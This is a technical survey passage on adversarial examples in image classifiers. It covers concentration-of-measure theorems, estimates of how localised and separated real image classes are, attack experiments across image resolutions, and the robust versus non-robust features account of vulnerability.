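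Some high-dimensional distributions are not concentrated. Suppose that half of the data lie in one small cluster and half in another, 100 units away. Each cluster has probability one half, and no point in one is within 50 units of the other. So α(50) is one half, and the theorem gives an attacker with a budget of 50 no guarantee unless the classifier is wrong more than half the time. Whether image data resemble this case or the Gaussian one is an empirical question. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness assumes a related condition, isoperimetry.

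### What each theorem assumes

Two papers had used the same geometry earlier in 2018. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, studied points on spheres. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, assumed that a smooth function produces the images from Gaussian values. Shafahi and colleagues treated images as points in the unit cube, where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.

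| | Premise about the data | Premise about the classifier | Notion of adversarial example | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over a sphere of radius 1 | Makes some errors | Error region | Average distance to an error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√d |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of independent Gaussian values | Gives no label to more than half of the data | Change of prediction | Most inputs are close to a change of label if there are many Gaussian values |
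| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Error rate above α(b) | Error region | More than half of inputs lie within b of an error |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Probability density of the class never exceeds U | Assigns the class to at most half of the cube | Corrupted instance | Nearly all inputs of the class are wrong or close to another label, unless U is very large |

The results for spheres and Lévy families do not apply to a perfect classifier, which has no error region. Mahloujifar and colleagues also prove a version of their result about changes in prediction, which does not depend on the classifier making errors.

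### An experiment where the premises hold

Gilmer and colleagues built a task to which their theorem applies exactly. Each input is a random point in 500 dimensions, on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier must tell which. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on another 20 million. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that keeps each point on its own sphere, so the correct answer cannot change. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

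An average distance this short can occur even when the error rate is tiny. For an error rate of one in 10 million in 500 dimensions, the theorem implies that the average distance is at most about 0.23. When the team trained the same network in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

They also trained 60 networks of three kinds, from one with a single hidden layer to one with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever a network made enough errors for them to estimate its error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical limit. Size and architecture had little effect on the relation between error rate and distance.

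Some networks had no adversarial examples because they made no errors. The simple network's boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, one for each direction. It separates the spheres perfectly if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned such a boundary. With a million training points, well over half of the coefficients fell outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was no more than 10⁻¹¹. On a typical input, the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out, but an attacker can move the input in directions where they do not. Even a network that started with a perfect boundary acquired adversarial examples within 1,000 steps of further training, because training reduces the average loss rather than the number of errors.

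Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, for this task, only a lower error rate can make a classifier substantially more robust, and that adversarial examples are ordinary errors that happen to lie near a given input. Both conclusions are doubtful for images. On MNIST, an ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, and the nearest error that an attack found was at an average distance of 1.3 from the input. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues made twice as many errors, but the nearest one found was almost four times as far away on average.

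In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested the second conclusion on an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors clustered near the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the images hard. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the attack was restricted to images that the task could generate, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the remaining ones resembled the test errors. Most of the original adversarial errors therefore lay outside the data distribution, where a theorem about errors on the data does not apply.

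### Theorems that cover perfect classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues assume that nature produces an image in two steps. It draws k independent Gaussian values, which might stand for lighting, position or shape, and a function g turns them into pixels. If g has Lipschitz constant L, a change of length t in the Gaussian values alters the image by at most Lt. Suppose that the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images. The images outside a given class then correspond to at least half of the Gaussian distribution, so nearly all of that class lies close to them. The share of images whose label changes within distance η is at least

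1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/2L²)

which is 83% at η = 2L. If the scale of the pixels makes a typical image √k long, a change of 2L with L = 1 is 20% of the image's length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000.

The dimension that matters here is k, not the number of pixels. Copying every pixel to make a larger image multiplies L and the length of the image by the same factor, so the theorem predicts no change in relative vulnerability. For equally common classes, the limit on the median distance falls from 0.67L with two classes to 0.36L with ten and 0.20L with a thousand. The limit is exact when flat boundaries separate the classes in the space of Gaussian values. Classes broken up into many separate regions are easier to attack.

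The same reasoning gives an explanation for transfer between models. If two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the images, then for at least the share of images given above minus 2δ, a single small change to the image alters both classifiers' answers, though not necessarily to the same wrong label.

In a numerical test, Fawzi and colleagues trained an image generator with k = 100 on CIFAR-10 and attacked classifiers on its output. The theorem implies that at least a quarter of the images have an adversarial version within a distance of 10% of the image's length. The measured distance was about 0.02% for ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The theoretical limit may be larger than necessary, because it relies on a conservative estimate of how smooth the generator is. Even so, it is 50 times the distance measured for the adversarially trained network, so it leaves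 most of that network's vulnerability unexplained.

The theorem assumes that images come from a smooth function of very many Gaussian values, and it applies to any classifier, including human vision. If small changes cannot fool people, then natural images cannot meet that assumption, a conclusion Fawzi and colleagues accept.

Shafahi and colleagues make no assumption about how images arise, only that the probability density of a class never exceeds U. An even spread over the cube has U = 1. If the classifier assigns the class to at most half of the cube, the points with other labels fill at least half. Enlarging that half by ε covers all but a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε), and a class with density U can have at most U times that probability in the uncovered part. The share of the class that is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an l2 distance of ε is therefore at least

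1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent by mistake. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected it to π, in line with the proof.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.3%. A change of length 1, spread evenly over the image, shifts each value by less than five grey levels at d = 3,072 and by less than one at d = 150,528. For data of this kind, nearly every input would be vulnerable to an invisible change.

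However, the premise about U is fragile. If a class is evenly spread except that some of its values use only half of their range, each such value doubles U. At d = 3,072 and ε = 1.7, the largest l2 change under the usual limit of 8/255 per value, 18 restricted values are enough to remove the guarantee. At d = 150,528, where the same limit gives ε = 12.2, it takes 678. Both are only about half a percent of the values. The class may still be vulnerable without the guarantee, but the theorem no longer shows that it is.

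The result is also much weaker for l∞ budgets. For example, if a classifier's answer depends only on whether one pixel value is above 0.5, every input is within an l2 distance of 0.5 of the boundary, which is tiny compared with the diagonal of the cube. But an attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255 can alter the answer for only 6% of evenly spread inputs, because changing the other values has no effect.

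If the classifier is perfect, these changed inputs may not count as failures. A perfect classifier answers correctly wherever the data have a true label. If its answer changes, then either the new input belongs to the other class or it lies where no real data occur. In the first case the classes are close together, and a person should change their answer too. Shafahi and colleagues also mention letting the classifier answer "don't know" over most of the cube. An attacker could still push images into that region, but would get a refusal instead of a wrong label.

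### Attacks that choose the wrong answer

An attacker may want a particular wrong label, and the region with that label could be very small. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. Their proof first enlarges the target region until it fills more than half of the cube. For a region of volume V, this takes a distance of about

√(ln(1/V)/π)

or 0.86 if the region fills a tenth of the cube and 1.48 if it fills a thousandth. From there the earlier argument applies, and a further distance ε reaches all but a share U exp(−πε²) of the source class.

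The extra distance needed to reach a chosen label does not depend on d, while the l2 change permitted by a fixed limit per value grows as √d. For a region that fills a thousandth of the cube, the extra distance is 85% of the permitted change of 1.7 at d = 3,072, but only 12% of the permitted change of 12.2 at d = 150,528. The theory thus predicts that for large inputs the extra distance becomes almost negligible relative to the permitted change.

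Unlike the untargeted theorem, this result also requires every label to keep at least a fixed share of the cube as d grows. That is plausible for a fixed list of classes, but not for a system whose number of possible outputs grows with the size of its input. The theorem also uses the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, the attack could succeed only if the classifier already mistook some members of the source class for the target.

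### Whether an attacker can find the nearby error

All of these proofs show that an error exists, but not how to reach it. Random noise of the same length as the adversarial perturbation would rarely reach one, so the attacker needs to know the direction, which concentration of measure does not provide.

Finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, as Gilmer and colleagues note, so no efficient method can work for every network unless P = NP. But attackers rarely need the nearest error, and for some distributions an efficient search provably succeeds. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves that an attack running in time polynomial in d succeeds when the input's values are independent and the attacker may replace a limited number of them. The proof requires a larger error rate than the existence theorem, which covers error rates that shrink almost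 exponentially with d. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) narrows the gap by allowing any error rate that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/d.

A classifier might still be secure if its nearby errors exist but are infeasible to find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) defines this kind of security as a game, as cryptographers do. A classifier is computationally robust if no attacker with limited computing power can win the game much more often than some base rate. The earlier search results do not rule this out, since they don't cover other distributions or l∞ budgets.

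Errors have not been very hard to find in the networks that researchers have attacked. PGD found errors near the theoretical limit on the concentric spheres, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it found them at about the distance predicted from the networks' errors on noisy images. In these experiments the attacker could compute the network's gradient, which gives a direction to search in, while the existence proofs do not. For images and speech, the evidence that attackers can find nearby errors comes from experiments like these, because nobody knows the distribution of such data well enough to prove that they can.

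## Whether real images fit the theorems, and what higher resolution does

The concentration theorems constrain image classifiers only if the distribution of images is concentrated. Nobody can write down that distribution, but researchers have tested the premise on large samples of photographs.

### Concentration in MNIST and CIFAR-10

The quantity to estimate is h(m, b), the smallest share of images on which a classifier with error rate m can be vulnerable to changes of up to b. To show that h is small, it is enough to find one set of images with total probability m such that few images lie within b of it.

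In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for such sets among simple shapes, because a complicated set can fit a sample without fitting the distribution behind it. For l∞ budgets, the search has four steps:

1. Rank the training images by how crowded their surroundings are, using the distance to the 50th nearest image.
2. Group the most crowded images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
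3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error set, and adjust how many images the boxes cover until the error set has probability m.
4. Enlarge the error set by b and count the test images inside it.

A better set may always exist, so the result is an upper limit on h, apart from sampling error. The table compares the sets they found with trained networks that have similar error rates. The network in the l2 row comes from Schott and colleagues (2019), and the others come from Mądry and colleagues.

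| Data and budget | Error set: share before and after enlarging | Robust network: errors before and under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l∞ 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| MNIST, l2 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

On MNIST with the l∞ budget, the network is close to the estimated limit. In the other two cases, the network is far from the limit, and concentration cannot explain the gap. On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set with a more typical error rate of 5.94%, which grew to only 18.13%.

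These figures still overstate the effect of concentration. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces, for which a short formula gives the distance to any image. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this raised the best robust accuracy that concentration is known to permit from about 82% to above 93%. An error set of 5% therefore need not grow beyond 7%.

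Prescott and colleagues also extended the Gaussian inequality to values that vary together, which helps explain why images escape it. With an l2 budget t, the share of inputs within reach of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + t/s)

where s is the largest standard deviation of the data in any direction. Suppose that pixel values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If they are independent, s is also 0.2. The usual l2 budget of 1.7 for a 32 by 32 image is then 8.7 standard deviations, and an attacker can reach an error from practically every image.

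Now suppose images also differ in overall brightness, so that each image has some amount added equally to all its values, and that this amount has a standard deviation of 0.1. In the direction that brightens all pixels together, the standard deviation is then at least 0.1 × √d, or 5.5, so the same budget is only 0.31 standard deviations. A classifier that errs only on the brightest 5% of images would be vulnerable on about 9% of them. At 224 by 224, the budget and the standard deviation both grow sevenfold, so the vulnerable share stays at about 9%.

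These results concern sets of images, and nobody has trained a classifier whose errors form such a set. Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that finding one could be infeasible. The estimates show that concentration does not force CIFAR-10 classifiers to be as vulnerable as they are, but not how to make them less vulnerable. They also cover only small images, so they do not settle whether photographs become more concentrated at higher resolution.

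### Localised data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer is that the data must be localised, which means that nearly all of a class lies in a region of exponentially small volume:

volume ≤ C e^(−ad)

for some constant C and some exponent a above zero. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", but this is a different property from concentration of measure. Points spread evenly over the unit cube are concentrated in the earlier sense and not localised at all. Points spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.05 are both.

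The proof that robustness requires localisation takes three steps. It assumes that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1.

1. If a classifier resists changes of length ε on all but a share δ of a class, then the rest of the class lies more than ε inside the region that has the class's label.
2. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a result about volumes, removing a layer of thickness ε from such a region multiplies its volume by at most (1 − ε)^d, which is below e^(−εd).
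3. All but a share δ of the class therefore lies in a set with volume at most C e^(−εd), where C is the volume of the whole region.

With ε = 0.01, the factor is below one in 20 trillion for d = 3,072 and below 10⁻⁶⁵³ for d = 150,528. It is so small because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its surface, so a class that lies away from the surface can occupy only a tiny fraction of that volume.

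The theorem guarantees localisation for at least one class, and for all classes if they are equally common. Otherwise, there can be trivial exceptions. For example, if 95% of images show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is very robust almost regardless of how the images are distributed.

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes are separated as well as localised. Localisation alone is not enough, because all the classes might occupy the same small region. Suppose that each class has a set containing all but a share δ of the class, and that at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier fails under attack on at most δ + γ of the inputs. It gives a class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, though points where these regions overlap need separate treatment.

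They illustrate this with two classes on a sphere of radius 1. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, and its density rises without limit towards that point. The other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for the first class, because the theorem requires a bounded density. A flat boundary between the classes is robust in any dimension. The first class's points have distances from the fixed point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so an attacker who can move each point by at most 0.01 can push only a tenth of them across the boundary.

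Pal and colleagues argue that photographs must be localised because people still recognise them after small changes. The argument assumes that human vision is a robust classifier, and it gives no method for building another.

Pal and colleagues built a provably robust classifier for one kind of localised data, in which each class lies near a flat subspace of low dimension. The classifier represents an input as a combination of training images and takes a vote among their labels. They proved that the vote cannot change within a certain region around the input, which can extend much further in some directions than in others. On MNIST, they compared the classifier with randomized smoothing, a standard method that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Attacks inside the proven region pushed the smoothed network's accuracy below chance, while the new classifier could still recover the right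 digit. Photographs of natural scenes may not lie near flat subspaces, which Pal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### The distance between classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures how far apart classes are in four datasets by finding, for every image, the nearest training image with a different label. The datasets include SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers some of the ImageNet classes. All figures are l∞ distances.

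| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual budget | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Smallest distance between training images of different classes | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images. In SVHN, this affects three of the 73,257 images.

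Yang and colleagues then proved that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible example, and a change smaller than r cannot bring another class nearer. If the CIFAR-10 figure held for the whole distribution, r would be 0.106, or 27 grey levels, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

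However, a high-dimensional sample can look well separated even when the classes touch. For example, random points in the unit cube with d = 3,072 can be split into two classes by whether their average value is above or below one half. In a sample of 50,000 points, the closest two would almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart in the l∞ norm, over four times the distance in CIFAR-10. Yet raising every value by 8/255 moves the average by six standard deviations, which is enough to move practically any point from the lower class into the upper one. Distances between sampled images are therefore weak evidence of the distance between the classes.

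Yang and colleagues recognise that their theorem applies to whole classes, while they measured only samples. Their measurements still show that these benchmarks contain almost no contradictory images that would rule out high robust accuracy on the test set. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of trained networks to the training methods. The most robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on test images, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap.

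### How much volume image classes fill

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested localisation directly on three collections of photographs and generated images:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to tell which of 10 generators made each one.

They shrank the images to several resolutions, so that the subjects stay the same while d changes. For each class, they drew the smallest box around the images, with its sides along the directions in which the class varies most and least. The exponent is then

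λ = −ln(volume of the box) / d

and e^(−λ) is the average length of a side (the geometric mean). The average exponent for VegSeed rises from 0.80 at 32 by 32 to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the average side shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05. Over the same range it rises from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

These estimates required heavy data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the original images. A box fitted to the images has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. A 96 by 96 image has 27,648 values, one per dimension, but a VegSeed class has only 300 images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. Each seed photograph yielded 100 versions. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true distribution.

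The augmentation probably makes the exponents too large, because a hundred versions of one photograph vary less than a hundred different photographs would. At 96 by 96 there are also barely more images than dimensions, which makes the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. Even with independent, normally distributed images, this effect alone would raise the exponent by nearly 0.4 between 32 by 32 and 96 by 96, compared with the measured increase of 2.1 for VegSeed.

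Errors of this size do not rescue the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. If a class lies inside a box of volume e^(−λd), its density U must reach at least e^(λd) somewhere. The guaranteed share of vulnerable images is then at most

1 − exp(λd − πε²)/(2πε)

which is below zero, and so empty, until ε reaches about √(λd/π). For VegSeed at 32 by 32, that is √(0.80 × 3,072/π) ≈ 28. Two random points in the cube are typically only 22.6 apart.

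| VegSeed | 32 by 32 | 64 by 64 | 96 by 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension d | 3,072 | 12,288 | 27,648 |
| Average exponent λ | 0.80 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Guarantee is empty below an l2 change of | 28 | 84 | 160 |
| Typical distance between random points | 22.6 | 45 | 68 |
| Distance from all black to all white | 55 | 111 | 166 |
| l2 change allowed by 8/255 per value | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

The theorem guarantees nothing at the usual budget unless the exponent is below about 0.004, which is 200 times smaller than the lowest average in the table. For an exponent that small, a class would have to fill more than 99% of the cube's width in an average direction.

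Shafahi and colleagues noted that images might lie on a surface with no volume, where U is infinite, and suggested adding a little random noise to give the data a finite density. This does not help much, because with noise of up to 8/255 either way, the density can still be close to 16^d, an exponent of about 2.8.

Classifiers may still be vulnerable on real images even if a theorem's guarantee of adversarial examples is empty for those images. Localisation is necessary for robustness and would be sufficient with separation, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that separation is generally intractable to check for real images. Localised data can also be concentrated, like the points in the small cube, so the theorems about classifiers that make errors could still apply. Experiments are needed to determine whether higher resolution makes classifiers more vulnerable.

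### Attacks at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, one for every combination of three datasets, four resolutions (64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side), four architectures and four defence settings. The architectures were MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI. The defence settings were no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and denoising by another network.

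They attacked each network with PGD and recorded the smallest change that altered the label of each correctly classified image. Their measure is the mean squared error needed to succeed on 90% of these images. The table gives this error for the most robust of the 16 models at each resolution, and for the undefended CLIP model on VegSeed. Multiplying the error by d and taking the square root gives the l2 length.

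| | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension d | 12,288 | 49,152 | 196,608 | 480,000 |
| **Mean squared error, in millionths** | | | | |
| VegSeed, most robust | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| Food-30, most robust | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| ResynthDB, most robust | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| VegSeed, CLIP without defence | 1.74 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| **l2 length** | | | | |
| VegSeed, most robust | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
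| Food-30, most robust | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, most robust | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| VegSeed, CLIP without defence | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The attacks become much easier when measured per pixel. The required error falls 15-fold on VegSeed, about 6-fold on Food-30 and 22-fold on ResynthDB. For the most robust VegSeed model, the typical change per value drops from 6.6 grey levels to 1.7. The error also falls for all 32 combinations of architecture and defence on Food-30 and ResynthDB.

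On Food-30, the l2 length of the attacks increases between 64 and 400 pixels for all 16 combinations, so by this measure the models become harder to attack. On ResynthDB, the length increases for every EfficientNet and CLIP model, falls for every ResNet-50 model, and falls or stays the same for MobileNet. ResynthDB's classes differ only in the faint traces that each generator leaves, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that such weak cues amplify the effect of resolution.

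Both descriptions are correct. The error per pixel better indicates whether a person would notice the attack. In most of these cases, the extra pixels don't help an attacker whose total l2 change is limited.

The CLIP model resizes every image to 224 by 224 before processing it, so the encoder always receives 150,528 values. The tenfold fall in its required error therefore cannot come from a larger input to the encoder. Higher resolution does give the attacker more control over that input. By changing an image with 12,288 values, the attacker can reach fewer than a tenth of the directions in the encoder's input, but with 480,000 values the attacker can reach far more. Images also contain more detail at 400 pixels, and the classifier may have learned to rely on it. The l2 lengths in the table assume that the attacker changes the image before it is resized. If the change comes afterwards, d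 is the same in all four cases, and the length falls from 0.51 to 0.16.

### Attacks that choose the wrong label

The theorem on targeted attacks predicts that the extra perturbation needed to force a particular wrong label, rather than any wrong label, becomes negligible at high resolution. Averaged over target classes, a targeted attack on the most robust VegSeed model needed 3.8 times the mean squared error of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On Food-30 the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels, then rose to 3.9. For the hardest target class, the ratio at 400 pixels was between 3 and 6.5.

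Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues take the smaller absolute difference in error on all three datasets as support for the theorem, but every error in the experiment shrank. In l2 length, the extra distance fell from 2.7 to 2.3 on VegSeed but rose from 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30 and from 0.8 to 1.2 on ResynthDB. The relative difference falls on two datasets, as predicted, but is still far from negligible at 480,000 dimensions. The proof also assumes a bounded density, which the volume estimates contradict.

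### Copied pixels

Shrinking a photograph removes both detail and dimensions, so these experiments cannot separate their effects. Enlarging an image by copying its pixels can, because this raises d without adding any new information.

Shafahi and colleagues replaced each pixel of an MNIST image with a b by b block of identical pixels and proved that the best achievable robustness per pixel stays the same. If every classifier of the small images has adversarial examples within distance ε for some share of the inputs, every classifier of the large images has them within bε for the same share, and vice versa. This is because a classifier of large images can average each block and pass the result to a classifier of small ones, and averaging shortens any perturbation by a factor of at least b.

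Ordinary training did not produce this solution. The networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained on enlarged digits were far more vulnerable than those trained on the originals. After adversarial training, the l2 change needed to fool the network doubled each time the side of the image doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, as the proof allows.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same input dimension (3,072 against 3,136) and the same number of classes. CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, so input dimension alone does not determine vulnerability. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater complexity of photographs, which spreads each class over more of the cube.

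Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and found that vulnerability rose with √d after ordinary training. Across image sizes, the networks had the same number of parameters, nearly the same structure and the same accuracy on unperturbed images. Stronger adversarial training reduced the rise, which disappeared at about the point where accuracy began to fall. Among adversarially trained networks of equal accuracy, those with larger images were no more vulnerable. The attacks changed each value by at most a fifth of a grey level, so the experiment does not establish the same result for the usual budget.

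During training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the difference increased with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training data, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at the start of training.

They also proved that layers that average neighbouring values could make the initial gradient independent of d. In CIFAR-10 tests, networks with such layers were more robust than networks without them. They were still less robust than the theorem predicts, because their gradients grew about tenfold during training.

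Higher resolution can even help when it adds real detail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues assembled about 80,000 ImageNet images in 12 classes and trained networks on them at 256 by 256 pixels and at smaller sizes. Ordinarily trained networks were again more vulnerable at higher resolution. With adversarial training, however, the full-size images gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness than the smaller ones.

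This seems to conflict with the results of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, whose adversarially trained models could still be fooled by much smaller changes per pixel at 400 pixels than at 64. Their training may explain the difference. It used attacks that took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 and stopped as soon as the label changed. If each step has an l2 length of 0.01, no training attack changed an image by more than 2 in l2 distance at any resolution. The networks were then never trained to resist the same change per pixel at every resolution, which would have required attacks with a greater l2 length on larger images.

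### Which theories fit

Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies d by 39 and √d by 6.25. The linearity explanation's predictions depend on how training changes the scores. When the weights have their initial scaling, the gradient's l2 norm does not depend on d, so the l2 change needed to switch the predicted class grows only as fast as the gap between the scores. Tanay and Griffin's objection kept the typical weight fixed as d increased, so scores grew in proportion to d. If the weights shrink as 1/√d, the same scores grow as √d.

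| | Mean squared error needed | l2 length needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted if gradients keep their initial scaling and scores stay the same size | Falls 39-fold | Unchanged |
| Predicted if gradients keep their initial scaling and scores grow in proportion to √d | Unchanged | 6.25 times as long |
| Measured, most robust models | Falls 6- to 22-fold | 1.3 to 2.7 times as long |
| Measured, CLIP without defence on VegSeed | Falls 10-fold | 2.0 times as long |

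The measurements lie between the two predictions. A plausible explanation is that training makes the scores grow with d, but more slowly than √d. This is unconfirmed, since nobody measured the scores in these experiments.

For data of bounded density, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues also puts the limit at a fixed l2 length, so the resolution trend alone does not distinguish it from the linearity explanation. Two other findings do distinguish them. First, the volume estimates show that the theorem's premise fails for these images by a wide margin. Second, ordinary networks become more vulnerable when images are enlarged just by copying pixels, although this does not change the limit set by the data. At least that part of the effect must come from the networks and their training, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue.

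Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues are more cautious and leave open whether geometry, data or architecture is responsible. Fine detail, unlike copied pixels, could make photographs more concentrated or bring classes closer together. But researchers have estimated concentration for CIFAR-10, and it explains only a small part of the vulnerability there. The resolution experiments fit the linearity explanation best, specifically the version in which ordinary training tends to produce √d growth but other training can reduce it.

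## Features that predict the label but that people do not perceive

The experiments with copied pixels suggest that networks acquire at least part of their vulnerability in training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers learn patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see and attackers can easily reverse. On this view, the change that makes a classifier label a panda a "gibbon" adds faint patterns that are good evidence of a gibbon in ordinary photographs.

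### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish three cases:

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least some ρ above zero.
- A useful feature is robust if the average of y · f(x + δ) stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst permitted δ for each input.
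- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push that average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

Whether a feature counts as robust depends on how much the attacker may change each value. For a linear feature f(x) = u · x + c and a limit of ε per value, the worst attack lowers the average from ρ to ρ − ε‖u‖₁. Suppose the average brightness of a photograph has a standard deviation of 0.1. Rescaling it to a variance of 1 gives ‖u‖₁ = 10, so an attack with a limit of 8/255 subtracts 0.31 from ρ, and brightness is robust if ρ is 0.5. If the strength of a faint checkerboard pattern, averaged over all pixels, has a standard deviation of 0.005, then ‖u‖₁ = 200 and the same limit subtracts 6.3. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the pattern is non-robust however well it predicts the label.

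Ordinary training rewards a feature only for predicting the label, so it does not favour brightness over the checkerboard. Adversarial training penalises reliance on the checkerboard, because an attacker can alter that pattern to make the classifier err.

Non-robust features do not require high dimension. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two bell-shaped classes with the same spread, for which the best classifier weights each direction in proportion to the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. For example, suppose each input has two values whose signs tend to match the class. The first, x₁, averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second, x₂, averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 97.7% accurate, and one that uses only x₂ is almost 100% accurate. The best classifier gives x₁ a weight of 4 and x₂ a weight of 250.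 A typical input is then only 0.12 from the boundary, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only x₁. This resembles the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin described, except that here the tilt improves accuracy on new data instead of overfitting the training data.

Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training in this setting makes the classifier act as if the data varied more in every direction. The relative increase is greatest where the variance was smallest, so weight moves from x₂ to x₁.

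### Training on images without non-robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to select them:

1. They took a CIFAR-10 training image x and recorded the output of the network's second-to-last layer, which holds the features that the network uses to choose a label.
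2. They picked another training image at random, without regard to its class.
3. They adjusted this second image in 1,000 small steps until the layer's output nearly matched the output for x.
4. They gave the result the label of x.

The new image should contain the robust network's features for x. Its other features come mostly from the random image, so they don't help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network normally on these images and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they built a second set of images from an ordinary network's features. The l2 budgets in the table come to about 1.2 and 2.3 grey levels per value if an attacker spreads the change evenly.

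| Training method and images | No attack | l2 budget 0.25 | l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images with a robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images with an ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

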